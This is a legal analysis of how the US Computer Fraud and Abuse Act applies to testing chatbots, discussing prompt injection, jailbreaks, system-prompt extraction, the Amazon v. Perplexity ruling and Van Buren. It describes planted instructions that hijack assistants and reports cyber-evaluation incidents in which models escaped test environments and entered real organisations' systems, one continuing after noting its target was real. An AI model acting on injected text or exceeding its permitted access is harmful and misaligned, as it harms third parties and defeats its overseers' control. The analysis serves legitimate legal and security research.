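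David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the article in December 2025. The article warns that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, because developers may conclude that prompt injection has a fix like the parameterised query. That fix works because a database can keep commands separate from values. A language model turns its whole prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The recruiter's instructions and the candidate's hidden line therefore go into the same calculation.

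Vendors can put labels around the CV to mark it as data, and can train the model to give less weight to commands inside the labels. But the labels are also tokens in the prompt, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey a planted command. Planted commands often still worked in the Gray Swan contest. Blocking known phrases helps little, because an attacker can keep rewording the command.

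NIST and David C agree on the cause of the problem, and their difference is mainly about what developers should learn from it. OWASP's 2026 list supports David C on the practical point: by Respan's account, it notes that prompt injection has no clean equivalent of a parameterised query. On whether a cure will ever come, David C wavers, writing in one place that there may never be a complete one and in another that the risk can't be mitigated. (Lawyers have drawn a different lesson from the comparison, about whether prompt injection is unauthorised access.)

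David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that has more powers than the person making a request and can be tricked into using them for that person. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and so thinks they should limit the damage it can do when someone confuses it. One suggestion is to give a model reading a stranger's text no more privileges than the stranger has. An assistant going through unsolicited email would then be unable to delete files, whatever instructions the email contained.

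The system around a chatbot can enforce firm limits on access even though the model itself enforces none. Suppose the clinic puts a chatbot in front of its appointments. If ordinary software adds the logged-in patient's identity to every database query, the patient will see only their own appointments, whatever they persuade the model to do. If the model writes the whole query and the database lets it read every row, a persuasive sentence can do what the stray quotation mark did. NIST mentions this possibility, that a user could manipulate a model's tools so that the system behind it runs the attacker's SQL.

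### "Is tricking a robot hacking?"

Legal scholars and computer scientists discussed the difference between fooling a model and breaking into a computer before today's chatbots existed. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) observe that "hacking" has come to mean breaking into a computer system. Newer techniques manipulate the machine-learning model that controls a device without breaching the computer's defences. Three of the five authors had shown that someone who understands a driverless car's vision system can make it misread a road sign. "You're not doing it by breaking into the system," Calo says in Stanford CIS's *Hackers tricked a Tesla, and it's a sign of things to come*.

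Boing Boing's *Danger Will Robinson* (2018) gives two of the paper's hypothetical cases. In one, a business founder defaces a stop sign to mislead a driverless car. In the other, a shoplifter changes her face with make-up so that a grocery shop's facial recognition won't identify her. The harm is physical in the first case and financial in the second, and the shoplifter has every right to wear make-up, while the founder has no right to touch the sign. The paper nevertheless treats the cases as closely analogous under the CFAA, because each person arguably transmits information to make a computer misperceive something.

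An unusual input can also carry a conventional attack. Tadayoshi Kohno, one of the authors, had worked on encoding DNA so that it would hack the machine that sequenced it. In Quartz's *A legal question for the AI age*, Calo says the law could view this as hacking. Classifying an input therefore requires knowing what it does inside the computer, because its physical form is of little help.

Calo and colleagues did not settle whether tricking an AI system counts as hacking, but they worried about the uncertainty that would follow if it did. They wanted the government to say what conduct it meant to cover. They also held the makers of AI products partly responsible, arguing that failing to anticipate tricking is as irresponsible as poor security in general.

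*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines a fairly narrow set of attacks: evasion, poisoning and data inversion. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, and inversion uses a model's answers to recover information about that data. As an example of evasion, the paper cites researchers who got Cylance's antivirus software to classify ransomware as safe by adding harmless code from an online gaming repository. The researchers got a wrong answer from the model without bypassing any component behind it.

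A jailbreak resembles evasion in that respect, but the answer need not be wrong. The car misread the sign and the antivirus software misclassified the ransomware, whereas the chatbot may have given the woman the right dose. The vendor objects that it answered at all. The founder who defaces a stop sign is also not using the car, and needs to know something about its vision system. The woman needs only a sentence of English, which she types as a customer into a box the vendor provided for that purpose.

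The recovery of training data has also changed with language models. NIST notes that inverting an image classifier produces pictures that resemble its training images but cannot directly reconstruct them. A language model, however, can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data word for word.

The largest change is that models can now use tools. A defaced sign might cause a car to crash, but it would not give anyone access to the manufacturer's customer records. Tricking a chatbot that is connected to a database might give someone that kind of access. In such a case, the 2018 contrast between tricking a model and breaking into a system no longer holds, because one act can do both.

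### Six hard cases

The table sorts six acts by technique, purpose and system. The purposes are examples, since an honest tester or a thief could perform the same act. The last column shows where the text goes and where the result comes from, but these technical facts alone don't settle the legal question of whether a person has "accessed" that system.

| Case | Technique | Possible purposes | System entered or reached |
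|---|---|---|---|
| A user coaxes a rude answer out of a shop's chatbot | Jailbreak, often by role play; also direct prompt injection if the system prompt demands politeness | Testing the safeguards; embarrassing the shop | The chat service; the model composes the insult on the spot |
| A user gets a chatbot to reproduce a newspaper article from memory | Extraction of training data; also a jailbreak if the model was meant to refuse | Gathering evidence of copying; reading without paying | The chat service; the text comes from the trained model, not from the newspaper's website |
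| A user gets a chatbot to reveal its system prompt | Prompt extraction, by a direct prompting attack | Checking the vendor's rules; copying the product; preparing another attack | The chat service; the text is already in the model's input but hidden from the user |
| A user gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's data | Direct prompt injection, or simply a question | Proving that data leaks; stealing it | The chat service and, in many products, a database behind it |
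| A stranger plants a web page that misleads someone else's assistant | Indirect prompt injection | Demonstrating a flaw; promoting a product; fraud | The stranger's own page, then the assistant that reads it |
| A person exploits a flaw in the vendor's web server | A conventional attack, such as SQL injection | Finding a flaw to report; theft | The server itself; the model plays no part |

NIST describes researchers who gave a model a single sentence from a New York Times article and then let it extend the text piece by piece. The result may suggest that the model memorised the article, but a chatbot that can search the web may be copying from a page it has just opened. The user sees the same words in both cases, although the copied text comes from a different computer. A tester who wants to show memorisation should switch the search tool off, if the product allows it.

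System prompts are often easy to extract. In one set of experiments that NIST cites, a few fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. OWASP tells developers to assume that people can discover system prompts and that the contents "should not be considered a secret", as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Despite this design advice, vendors may still regard their prompts as commercial secrets, and NIST acknowledges that they can be.

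When a chatbot reveals another customer's data, the data may come from the model's training material or from a tool that fetched it while the chatbot was answering. If several companies share a document store, a fault in its access controls can give one company's chatbot another company's files. An innocent question could then bring up a stranger's record without any prompt injection. The record may also be partly false. NIST warns that models sometimes attach real personal details to the wrong person, so a tester who sees a name beside a telephone number can't assume that the two belong together.

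When a tester plants instructions on a web page, the legal analysis depends largely on whose assistant reads them. The tester can send their own assistant to the page and watch what it does. But if the page is public, other people's assistants may follow the same instructions, and the tester may never learn whose they were. Who "accesses" a computer in that situation is one of the harder questions under the CFAA.

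An attacker can reach the web server without using the chatbot, but can also reach it through a chat message, so this case is not always easy to tell apart from the others. Some products pass a model's answer to other software without checking it. If a user gets the model to write code and a program on the server runs it, the user has attacked the server through the chat window. Respan lists this among the consequences of what OWASP calls improper output handling. A tester who only meant to see whether the model would write the code may not know, when sending the message, that anything will run it.

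## Access: who enters the computer

When the woman with the drug question sends her message, the vendor's servers process it, sometimes using other companies' servers as well. The CFAA's main offence of obtaining information, § 1030(a)(2)(C), applies to her only if she "accesses" one of those computers, and the statute does not define the word. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court defined it as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file, folder or database.

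Courts have sometimes assumed access without discussing it. The Ninth Circuit did this when it held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, taking it as given that the firm had entered Facebook's computers. AI agents make that harder to assume, because a user, a program and the program's maker may all contribute to a single click. The Ninth Circuit had to choose among the three in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes as the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents under the CFAA.

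### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Like Google Chrome, it runs on the user's own computer. It also has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that carries out tasks on websites.

Suppose a customer logs in to Amazon and asks the Assistant to find a kettle. Her browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The Assistant follows them in the browser, which requests the next page. Amazon's servers exchange data with the customer's computer and never directly with Perplexity's.

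Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it told the company again afterwards. A browser identifies itself to a website by sending a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that disclosed the Assistant, because disclosure would have let Amazon block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first succeeded in blocking the Assistant.

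Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in northern California, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a lawsuit continues. Though she had earlier indicated that it was a close call, she found "strong evidence" in her written order that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

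The International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, written before the appeal ruling, predicted that Amazon would probably win its case and argued that it probably should. The paper expressed less confidence that the CFAA was the right law for such disputes.

### Why the court held that the customer entered

On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. Perplexity had argued that none of its computers ever contacted Amazon's. It compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details without making Apple the shopper. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, while the Assistant acts by itself and takes directions from Perplexity's servers.

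For the technical facts, the panel relied on a brief from several groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online. The brief explained that only the browser communicates with a website's server. This did not settle the case, because a person can use a tool to enter a computer.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the panel read that word as meaning a person. It cited a dictionary and a definition in the federal criminal code, which Congress wrote for the chapter on firearms and which covers individuals and companies. The Assistant is neither, so the panel called it a tool, "however advanced". Perplexity is a company and can access a computer, so the panel asked whether it had used the Assistant to enter Amazon's. The panel held that the customer had entered it, with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots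 and sending instructions did not "by themselves" mean that Perplexity had gained entry.

The panel found support in the rule that courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's conduct were a crime, customers who asked the Assistant to buy a kettle might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. The judges thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted to expose those customers to criminal liability.

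The opinion gives the least explanation for why the customer's part in directing the Assistant outweighs Perplexity's. She chooses the task, but Perplexity's servers work out the steps, and the panel said that the Assistant depends on both. The law professor Eric Goldman discusses this problem in comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He expects courts to look closely at what each software provider does for its users, and to hold a provider responsible once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line". He cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which, as he understands the unclear facts, supplied software to ticket brokers and relayed their requests through its own internet addresses. McCarthy is more satisfied with the ruling and considers it a better precedent than the one it replaced.

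Orin Kerr, a law professor who has written extensively on the CFAA, proposed a test for shared passwords in 2016. If an account holder gives someone else her login, that person shares her authorisation only while acting as her agent. Kerr returns to this test in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026), published between the hearing and the decision. The test depends on whether the helper had permission, and it would matter much less whose computer sent the request.

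### How far the ruling reaches

The panel was judging Amazon's chances on an early record, and it left open whether other facts might show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to gain entry itself. It also did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had suffered the kind of loss the CFAA requires, or whether other legal claims might succeed. It noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

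The California claim failed for the same reason, although California defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer. The panel held that liability under this statute also depends on who gains access or causes it.

A developer's legal risk may depend heavily on where its agent runs. The risk is greater if the agent does not use the customer's computer as a relay, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). If Perplexity ran the browser in its own data centre, its servers would contact Amazon's directly. Perplexity would then lose its best argument, even if the customer typed the same request and received the same product.

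Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported in August that Amazon had asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court rejected the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit goes back to the district court. The ruling binds federal trial courts in California and eight other states, but courts elsewhere may disagree with it.

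### Typing, running a script and recording answers

A tester who types a prompt into a chat window accesses the chat service. The Ninth Circuit treated a customer browsing Amazon as someone who accesses Amazon's computers, and a person who messages a chatbot does much the same. Few testers will be able to dispute this part of the access element, but they may have stronger arguments about whether they access the computers behind the chat service.

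Suppose a tester asks a shop's chatbot for another customer's order, and the chatbot looks it up in a database. The tester could borrow Perplexity's argument and say that the vendor's software accessed the database, since her own computer never contacted it. But the court also held that an AI agent is a tool of the user who gives it a task, and on that reasoning the tester accessed the database through the chatbot. The ruling that protected Perplexity could therefore hurt a tester, because it attributes access to the user rather than the software's maker. The comparison is imperfect, since the Assistant ran on the customer's computer and this chatbot runs on the vendor's. If the tester did access the database, a court would still have to decide whether she was authorised to.

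A tester who writes a program to send 10,000 prompts overnight accesses the chat service just as surely as if she had typed them herself, even if the program uses another language model to compose the prompts. The volume may matter when a court considers damage, loss or a breach of the vendor's terms.

Who accesses the computer is less clear when one person supplies the software and another runs it. Someone who publishes a free testing toolkit has a good argument that they do not access the chatbots that strangers test with it. Perplexity won on this point even though its servers kept sending instructions while customers shopped. A firm that runs tests from its own servers through a client's account has a weaker argument, because its computers contact the vendor's directly.

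Researchers can also collect a chatbot's answers without sending any prompts themselves. In *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), a federal district court in California considered UpVoice 2021, a browser extension that recorded the data people received as they used Facebook normally and sent it to BrandTotal. The court held that the extension took only what Meta had already sent to those users and did not "proactively" access or communicate with Meta's servers. It declined to extend CFAA liability to such conduct, relying, as the Ninth Circuit later did, on the rule that resolves ambiguity in the defendant's favour.

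A research group could use the same design to study chatbots. If 500 volunteers install an extension that copies every answer they receive, the volunteers access the chatbot and the researchers only receive copies. An extension that also submits the researchers' prompts through the volunteers' accounts would be harder to defend. BrandTotal's extension was passive, and the Ninth Circuit considered the BrandTotal case an imperfect guide to the Assistant, which appeared to do more than collect data. The Assistant's makers won anyway, but their customers had chosen what it should do, whereas the researchers would choose what the second extension does.

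### Text planted for someone else's assistant

In an indirect prompt injection, the person who writes the harmful text may never contact the victim's computer. Suppose Ann puts a hidden instruction on her own website, and Ben asks his AI assistant to summarise the page. The assistant reads the instruction, opens Ben's mailbox and sends Ann one of his messages. Ann has obtained information from a protected computer, but it is not obvious that she entered it.

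On one view, it was Ben who entered the computer. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar point out in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that in such an attack an innocent third party, duped by the attacker, may be the one who unintentionally accesses the computer. They conclude that this would limit liability under § 1030(a)(2). The later Amazon ruling seems to strengthen the point. If the user accesses whatever the assistant opens, Ben entered his own mailbox, which he was entitled to do, and nobody gained unauthorised access to it.

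*Ignore Prior Instructions* (2026), an article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, argues that indirect injection falls through the cracks of cybercrime law.

The opposite view treats Ben and his assistant as Ann's instruments. Albert and colleagues discuss this theory for a related attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material they know a developer will use to train a model. On this theory, the attacker intends the access and uses the innocent party as a conduit. Albert and colleagues call the theory novel and say a court might not accept it.

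It may have better prospects than that suggests. The Ninth Circuit attributed the Assistant's acts to customers who had asked for them, but Ben asked for a summary and Ann's instruction replaced his request. The court expressly left open the case of someone who gains entry by controlling an agent, and Ann fits that description better than Perplexity did. Treating her as the one who entered would also not put innocent users at risk, one of the panel's main worries. In a prosecution, the government could also rely on 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a general rule of federal criminal law that punishes a person who wilfully causes someone else to do what would be a crime if they did it themselves. It is less clear that a private plaintiff could use a similar rule.

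The offence of intentionally causing damage by a transmission, § 1030(a)(5)(A), does not require access. Albert and colleagues compare a planted instruction to a cookie, a small file that a website leaves on a visitor's computer, because one court held that a company placing cookies had knowingly caused a transmission. But they note that the innocent user is arguably the one who transmits the harmful text.

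A tester can avoid most of these questions by directing only their own assistant, on their own accounts, to the planted page. The tester has then both written the instruction and started the assistant.

### When a company's test enters someone else's system

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' live systems. OpenAI (2026) had been measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The models got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained solutions to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI later added that its models had also used a small number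 of accounts on other services.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The review found six runs in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

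The three models involved behaved differently when signs appeared that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 noted this in its written reasoning and continued the attack. Mythos 5 raised the possibility but then reasoned that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Lawyers disagree about whether either company "intentionally accessed" anything. Access looks easier to prove than it was for Amazon, because Perplexity could point to customers who had given the Assistant its tasks and whose computers contacted Amazon's store. No customer was involved here, and if a model is only a tool, the companies that ran the tests were using it. With Claude, those companies could include both Anthropic, which supplied the model and the prompt, and Irregular, which provided the environment. OpenAI has also reported that its models reached the public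 internet through a misconfigured Irregular environment. An outside testing firm could therefore be accused of the intrusion alongside the laboratory that hired it.

Intent is harder to determine. As Albert and colleagues explain, courts treat an act as intentional when it was the defendant's conscious objective. The companies wanted their models to break into computers, but only test computers that they had permission to attack. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that OpenAI did not tell its models to attack Hugging Face and plainly meant to contain them. It also considers removing safeguards the normal way to measure a model's cyber abilities, but concedes that "It's OK if a robot does it" is an unsatisfying answer to real harm.

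Others would hold the companies to the standard that applies to people. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says that the acts OpenAI described would probably fall under the CFAA if a human had performed them. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that accounts of the incident would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

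The substitution is persuasive, but it assumes the disputed point. An employee who breaks into a computer has their own intention, which the law can often attribute to the employer. If a model is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held of the Assistant, it has no intention in law, so a prosecutor must show that the people who ran the test had one.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) try to avoid this problem by using § 1030(a)(5)(B), which applies to a person who "recklessly causes damage". They suggest that a company may be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, sets it to exploit software and leaves it some connection to the outside world. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The provision still requires that the person "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so the main obstacle remains.

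Their two precedents both involve intended entry. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through a network of computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car's system. Morris meant his program to spread to other people's computers, and Porsche meant its update to reach the cars. Both disputed responsibility for the effects. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, say that they never intended the entry.

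Leonard Bailey, who formerly led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. The department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on cybersecurity, thinks that claiming not to have known becomes a weaker defence with each incident. The first company could say that it did not know its models would behave this way, but after several such cases, he thinks, a company running the same kind of test acts at least knowingly. His argument would help prosecutors satisfy the department's policy more than the statute, because knowing that an intrusion may happen is not the same as making it one's objective.

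Political pressure to bring a case grew in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order cannot change what the statute requires. Cohen and colleagues noted in August that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Sokhansanj suggests in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) that Congress may need to act, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

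An outside tester who runs an agent against a chatbot could face the same dispute on a smaller scale. If the agent leaves the vendor's service and enters a stranger's computer, the tester can say, as the companies do, that they never meant it to go there. That defence depends on what the tester knew at the time. Anthropic discovered its incidents by reading old transcripts. In some of them, the model had written that its target was real and then carried on. A tester who read such a line as it appeared and let the agent continue would find it much harder to deny intending what the agent did next.

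## Authorisation: permission, technical barriers and terms of use

Once a court has decided who entered a computer, it must decide whether they were allowed to. The CFAA forbids two kinds of entry. A person acts "without authorization" if they have no permission to use the computer at all, such as a thief with a stolen password. A person "exceeds authorized access" if they may use the computer but take information from a part that is closed to them, such as a hospital porter whose login is for the staff rota but who finds a way into patients' records.

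The woman who asked for a drug's dose had her own account, so the vendor would have to argue that she had lost her permission, perhaps by breaking the terms of use. Whether the model's refusal can put part of the system off limits to her is a separate dispute. The Supreme Court's main ruling on these phrases, Van Buren v. United States, concerned a policeman who looked up a number plate.

### A police sergeant and a number plate

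The dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) began when Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and complained to the sheriff's office that Van Buren was trying to shake him down. In an FBI sting, Albo then offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up the number plate of a woman he had supposedly met at a strip club, to check that she was not an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login and found a record that the FBI had planted.

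His department allowed officers to use the database only for police work, and he knew it. Prosecutors charged him with exceeding authorised access, a jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, upheld the CFAA conviction.

In New York the same search would not have been a federal hacking crime, because the appeals court there had ruled in favour of a city policeman who used a database for personal reasons. Power Ventures (2017), in asking the Supreme Court to hear its dispute with Facebook, counted five appeals courts that punished people for misusing information they were entitled to see, and three that did not. In 2021 the Supreme Court listed four on each side and reversed Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three.

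### The gates test

Much of Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion is about the meaning of "so" in the statute's phrase "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to mean "in those circumstances", which would include the person's purpose. On that reading, an employee who could lawfully open a file to prepare for a meeting would commit a crime by opening the same file to help write a job application to a competitor.

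The majority read "so" as referring to the method the definition had just described, which is using a computer that one is authorised to access. On this reading, it matters only whether the person may obtain the information by using that computer. If Folder Y is open to an employee, her reasons for opening it are irrelevant. She breaks the law by taking a document from Folder X, which is closed to her, even if the personnel office would have given her a paper copy.

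The majority applied the same "gates-up-or-down" test to both statutory phrases. A person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular part of it. Under the government's reading, purpose would have mattered for access to a file but not for access to the computer that held it. Congress had also removed the word "purposes" from the statute in 1986, which counted against the government. Van Buren was allowed to retrieve number-plate records, so he did not exceed his authorised access by doing so for a bribe.

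### What a gate can be made of

In footnote 8, the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether limits in contracts and policies can too. Suppose an employer puts a password on one folder and marks another "managers only" without locking it. If only technical barriers count, a junior employee who opens the second folder has not bypassed a closed gate.

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that, under the majority's reading, an employee who played solitaire would be a criminal if the employer had forbidden all use of the "games" folder in Windows. That follows only if a written rule alone can make a folder off limits, a question the majority declined to answer.

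Other parts of the opinion favour a test based on technical barriers. In footnote 9 the majority linked its test to the CFAA's ban on trafficking in passwords, which concerns whether a user's credentials get them past a computer's access gate. An analysis in Lawfare reads this as suggesting that the test might rest on authentication, the process by which a computer checks who is logging in. The majority also disliked making a crime depend on whether an employer had worded its ban as one on "using a database" or on "using information from a database" for private ends. EFF infers that a company will not easily create a gate by wording its terms cleverly. It also reports that Orin Kerr, who had urged the Court to adopt a technical test, suggested the limitation may have been necessary to win six votes.

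In October 2025 the appeals court for the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, considered the question for employees. NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to intervene, reproduces the opinion. Nicole Durenleau, a manager at the debt-collection firm NRA, was at home with COVID in January 2021 when a state licence needed urgent renewal. She had forgotten a password and could not reach the firm's network. She gave her login details to a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, who logged in as Durenleau from the office, opened a spreadsheet of passwords and gave her the one she needed. The next day Badaczewski emailed her the whole spreadsheet. NRA, whose rules forbade employees to share passwords, sued both women under the CFAA.

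The court ruled for the women. NRA had given both of them access to its systems, so "the gates were up" even though its workplace rules prohibited what they did. The court held that, without evidence of "code-based hacking", current employees do not violate the CFAA by breaking workplace rules on computer use.

NRA objected that its firewall had kept Durenleau out of the system while she was at home. The court replied that she could have used the system at the office, and treated the restriction on home access as another company policy. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, since a firewall is a technical barrier by any ordinary definition. The result depends more on the fact that both women already worked at NRA than on how they got in.

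The Supreme Court declined to hear NRA's appeal on 30 March 2026, as Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026) reports. The refusal does not endorse the Third Circuit's ruling, so the question left open in footnote 8 remains unresolved in the rest of the country. The Third Circuit's holding also does not extend to customers, although its reasoning would help them.

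### A withdrawn permission and a public page

Two Ninth Circuit rulings come closer to an outside tester's position, because each concerned a company that kept using a website after the owner told it to stop.

Power Ventures asked its users for their Facebook usernames and passwords. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.* (2016), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the firm at first had implied permission to send its promotions through Facebook. Brooks Pierce's *Ninth Circuit Says You're Going to Jail for Visiting That Website* explains that Power could reasonably have thought its users' consent was enough until Facebook withdrew permission in a cease-and-desist letter of 1 December 2008. Facebook also blocked Power's internet address, and Power got round the block.

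The court held that a person violates the CFAA by entering a computer without permission or after the owner has explicitly revoked it. Once permission has been revoked, neither what the Ninth Circuit's summary of the ruling calls "technological gamesmanship" nor a third party's help is an excuse. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use, "without more", is not a violation.

The court explained why the users' consent was not enough by imagining a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank may turn him away even though his friend has given him permission to open the box (Seyfarth Shaw, *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc*, 2016).

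Power asked the court to reconsider, with Kerr's help. According to Patterson Belknap, it argued that Facebook had sent the letter because Power was breaking the terms of use, so the court was still punishing a breach of written terms. The objection has some force, but the letter, unlike the terms, told one named company that it could no longer access Facebook for any purpose. The Ninth Circuit kept its result, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2017.

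hiQ Labs received a similar letter and fared better. It used software to collect public profiles from LinkedIn, a professional networking site, and sold employers analyses of their staff, including predictions of who might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017 and tried to block its software. In the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the court upheld an order that prevented LinkedIn from cutting hiQ off from those profiles.

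The court divided computers into those open to everyone, those that require permission the visitor has, and those that require permission the visitor lacks. Access can be "without authorization" only where the owner requires permission. Anyone with a web browser could see the LinkedIn profiles, so in the court's view, banning one visitor from them did not make that visitor's access "without authorization". But Power had entered accounts that Facebook protected with usernames and passwords, so Facebook's letter could revoke Power's authorisation.

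hiQ had asked only for a temporary order, so it needed to raise no more than "serious questions" about the law. The court's reasoning is detailed and strongly worded, but it did not finally decide the case.

### A chatbot that needs no login

The *hiQ* ruling is the closest authority on chatbots that answer anyone who opens the page, and it favours the tester. If the vendor requires no permission, a notice forbidding tests has no permission to withdraw. In the states that the Ninth Circuit covers, even a letter addressed to the tester would probably not make further visits unauthorised, since LinkedIn's letter to hiQ did not. This reasoning does not extend to parts of the site that do require permission, such as other users' saved conversations.

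A vendor could try to distinguish *hiQ* on the ground that LinkedIn's members had chosen to publish their profiles, which LinkedIn did not own. A chatbot instead composes a new answer for each visitor, using a model that the vendor keeps private. The court mentioned ownership in its conclusion, but it sorted computers into three kinds by who may access them, and a page open to everyone belongs to the first kind whoever owns its contents. The tester's argument is therefore fairly strong in the Ninth Circuit. Courts elsewhere may follow *hiQ* but do not have to.

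### An account whose terms forbid testing

A login requirement changes the analysis because the tester then needs the vendor's permission, which the vendor grants at sign-up. Suppose a tester with a free account tests the chatbot's safeguards even though the terms forbid it. In the Ninth Circuit, that breach alone does not establish liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to the second rule in *Power Ventures*. The reasoning in *Van Buren* supports the same result elsewhere, but it is not conclusive because footnote 8 leaves open whether limits in contracts or policies count.

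Breaching a ban on testing in the terms of use is a weak basis for an unauthorised access claim, because such a ban usually concerns what people do after they enter, or why. In Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court held that Van Buren's improper purpose did not make his access a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although that purpose was far worse than a researcher's.

The majority also warned that if every breach of a computer-use policy were a crime, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens" would be criminals, including employees who read the news at work. The same reasoning would apply to people who embellish a dating profile, because websites also make access conditional on terms.

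Treating a breach of terms of use as unauthorised access also raises a problem of fair warning. The Ninth Circuit observed in 2012 that private policies are "lengthy, opaque, subject to change and seldom read", and the Third Circuit later quoted the passage. If breaching any clause could make access unauthorised, a vendor could decide what was a crime for its customers and change those rules overnight. Without that power, the vendor can still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

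The tester's position is weaker if the terms restrict who may enter. A clause such as "competitors may not open an account" applies whatever the person types into the chatbot. That makes it more like a gate than a ban on testing is, and footnote 8 leaves a court free to treat it as one. A researcher employed by a rival company may therefore face more risk than an academic who sends the same prompts.

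### False names and false professions

Using a false name on a service that anyone may join carries little CFAA risk. The majority in *Van Buren* listed "using a pseudonym on Facebook" among the ordinary acts that the government's reading of the statute would make criminal. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial court had reached a similar view about researchers who planned to create fictitious profiles on job sites. The tester gets only the access she would have had under her real name. An adult who registers as a 15-year-old may see a different version of the chatbot, but the vendor would have let her in under either age.

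Falsely claiming a profession is riskier if the vendor admits only members of that profession. Suppose a medical chatbot is for doctors only, but the sign-up page just has a box marked "I am a doctor" and nobody checks the answer. A tester who ticks it without being a doctor can argue that she broke only a term of use, while the vendor can argue that it gave permission only to doctors. *Van Buren* does not settle the argument, because footnote 8 leaves open whether a written condition of this kind can be a gate.

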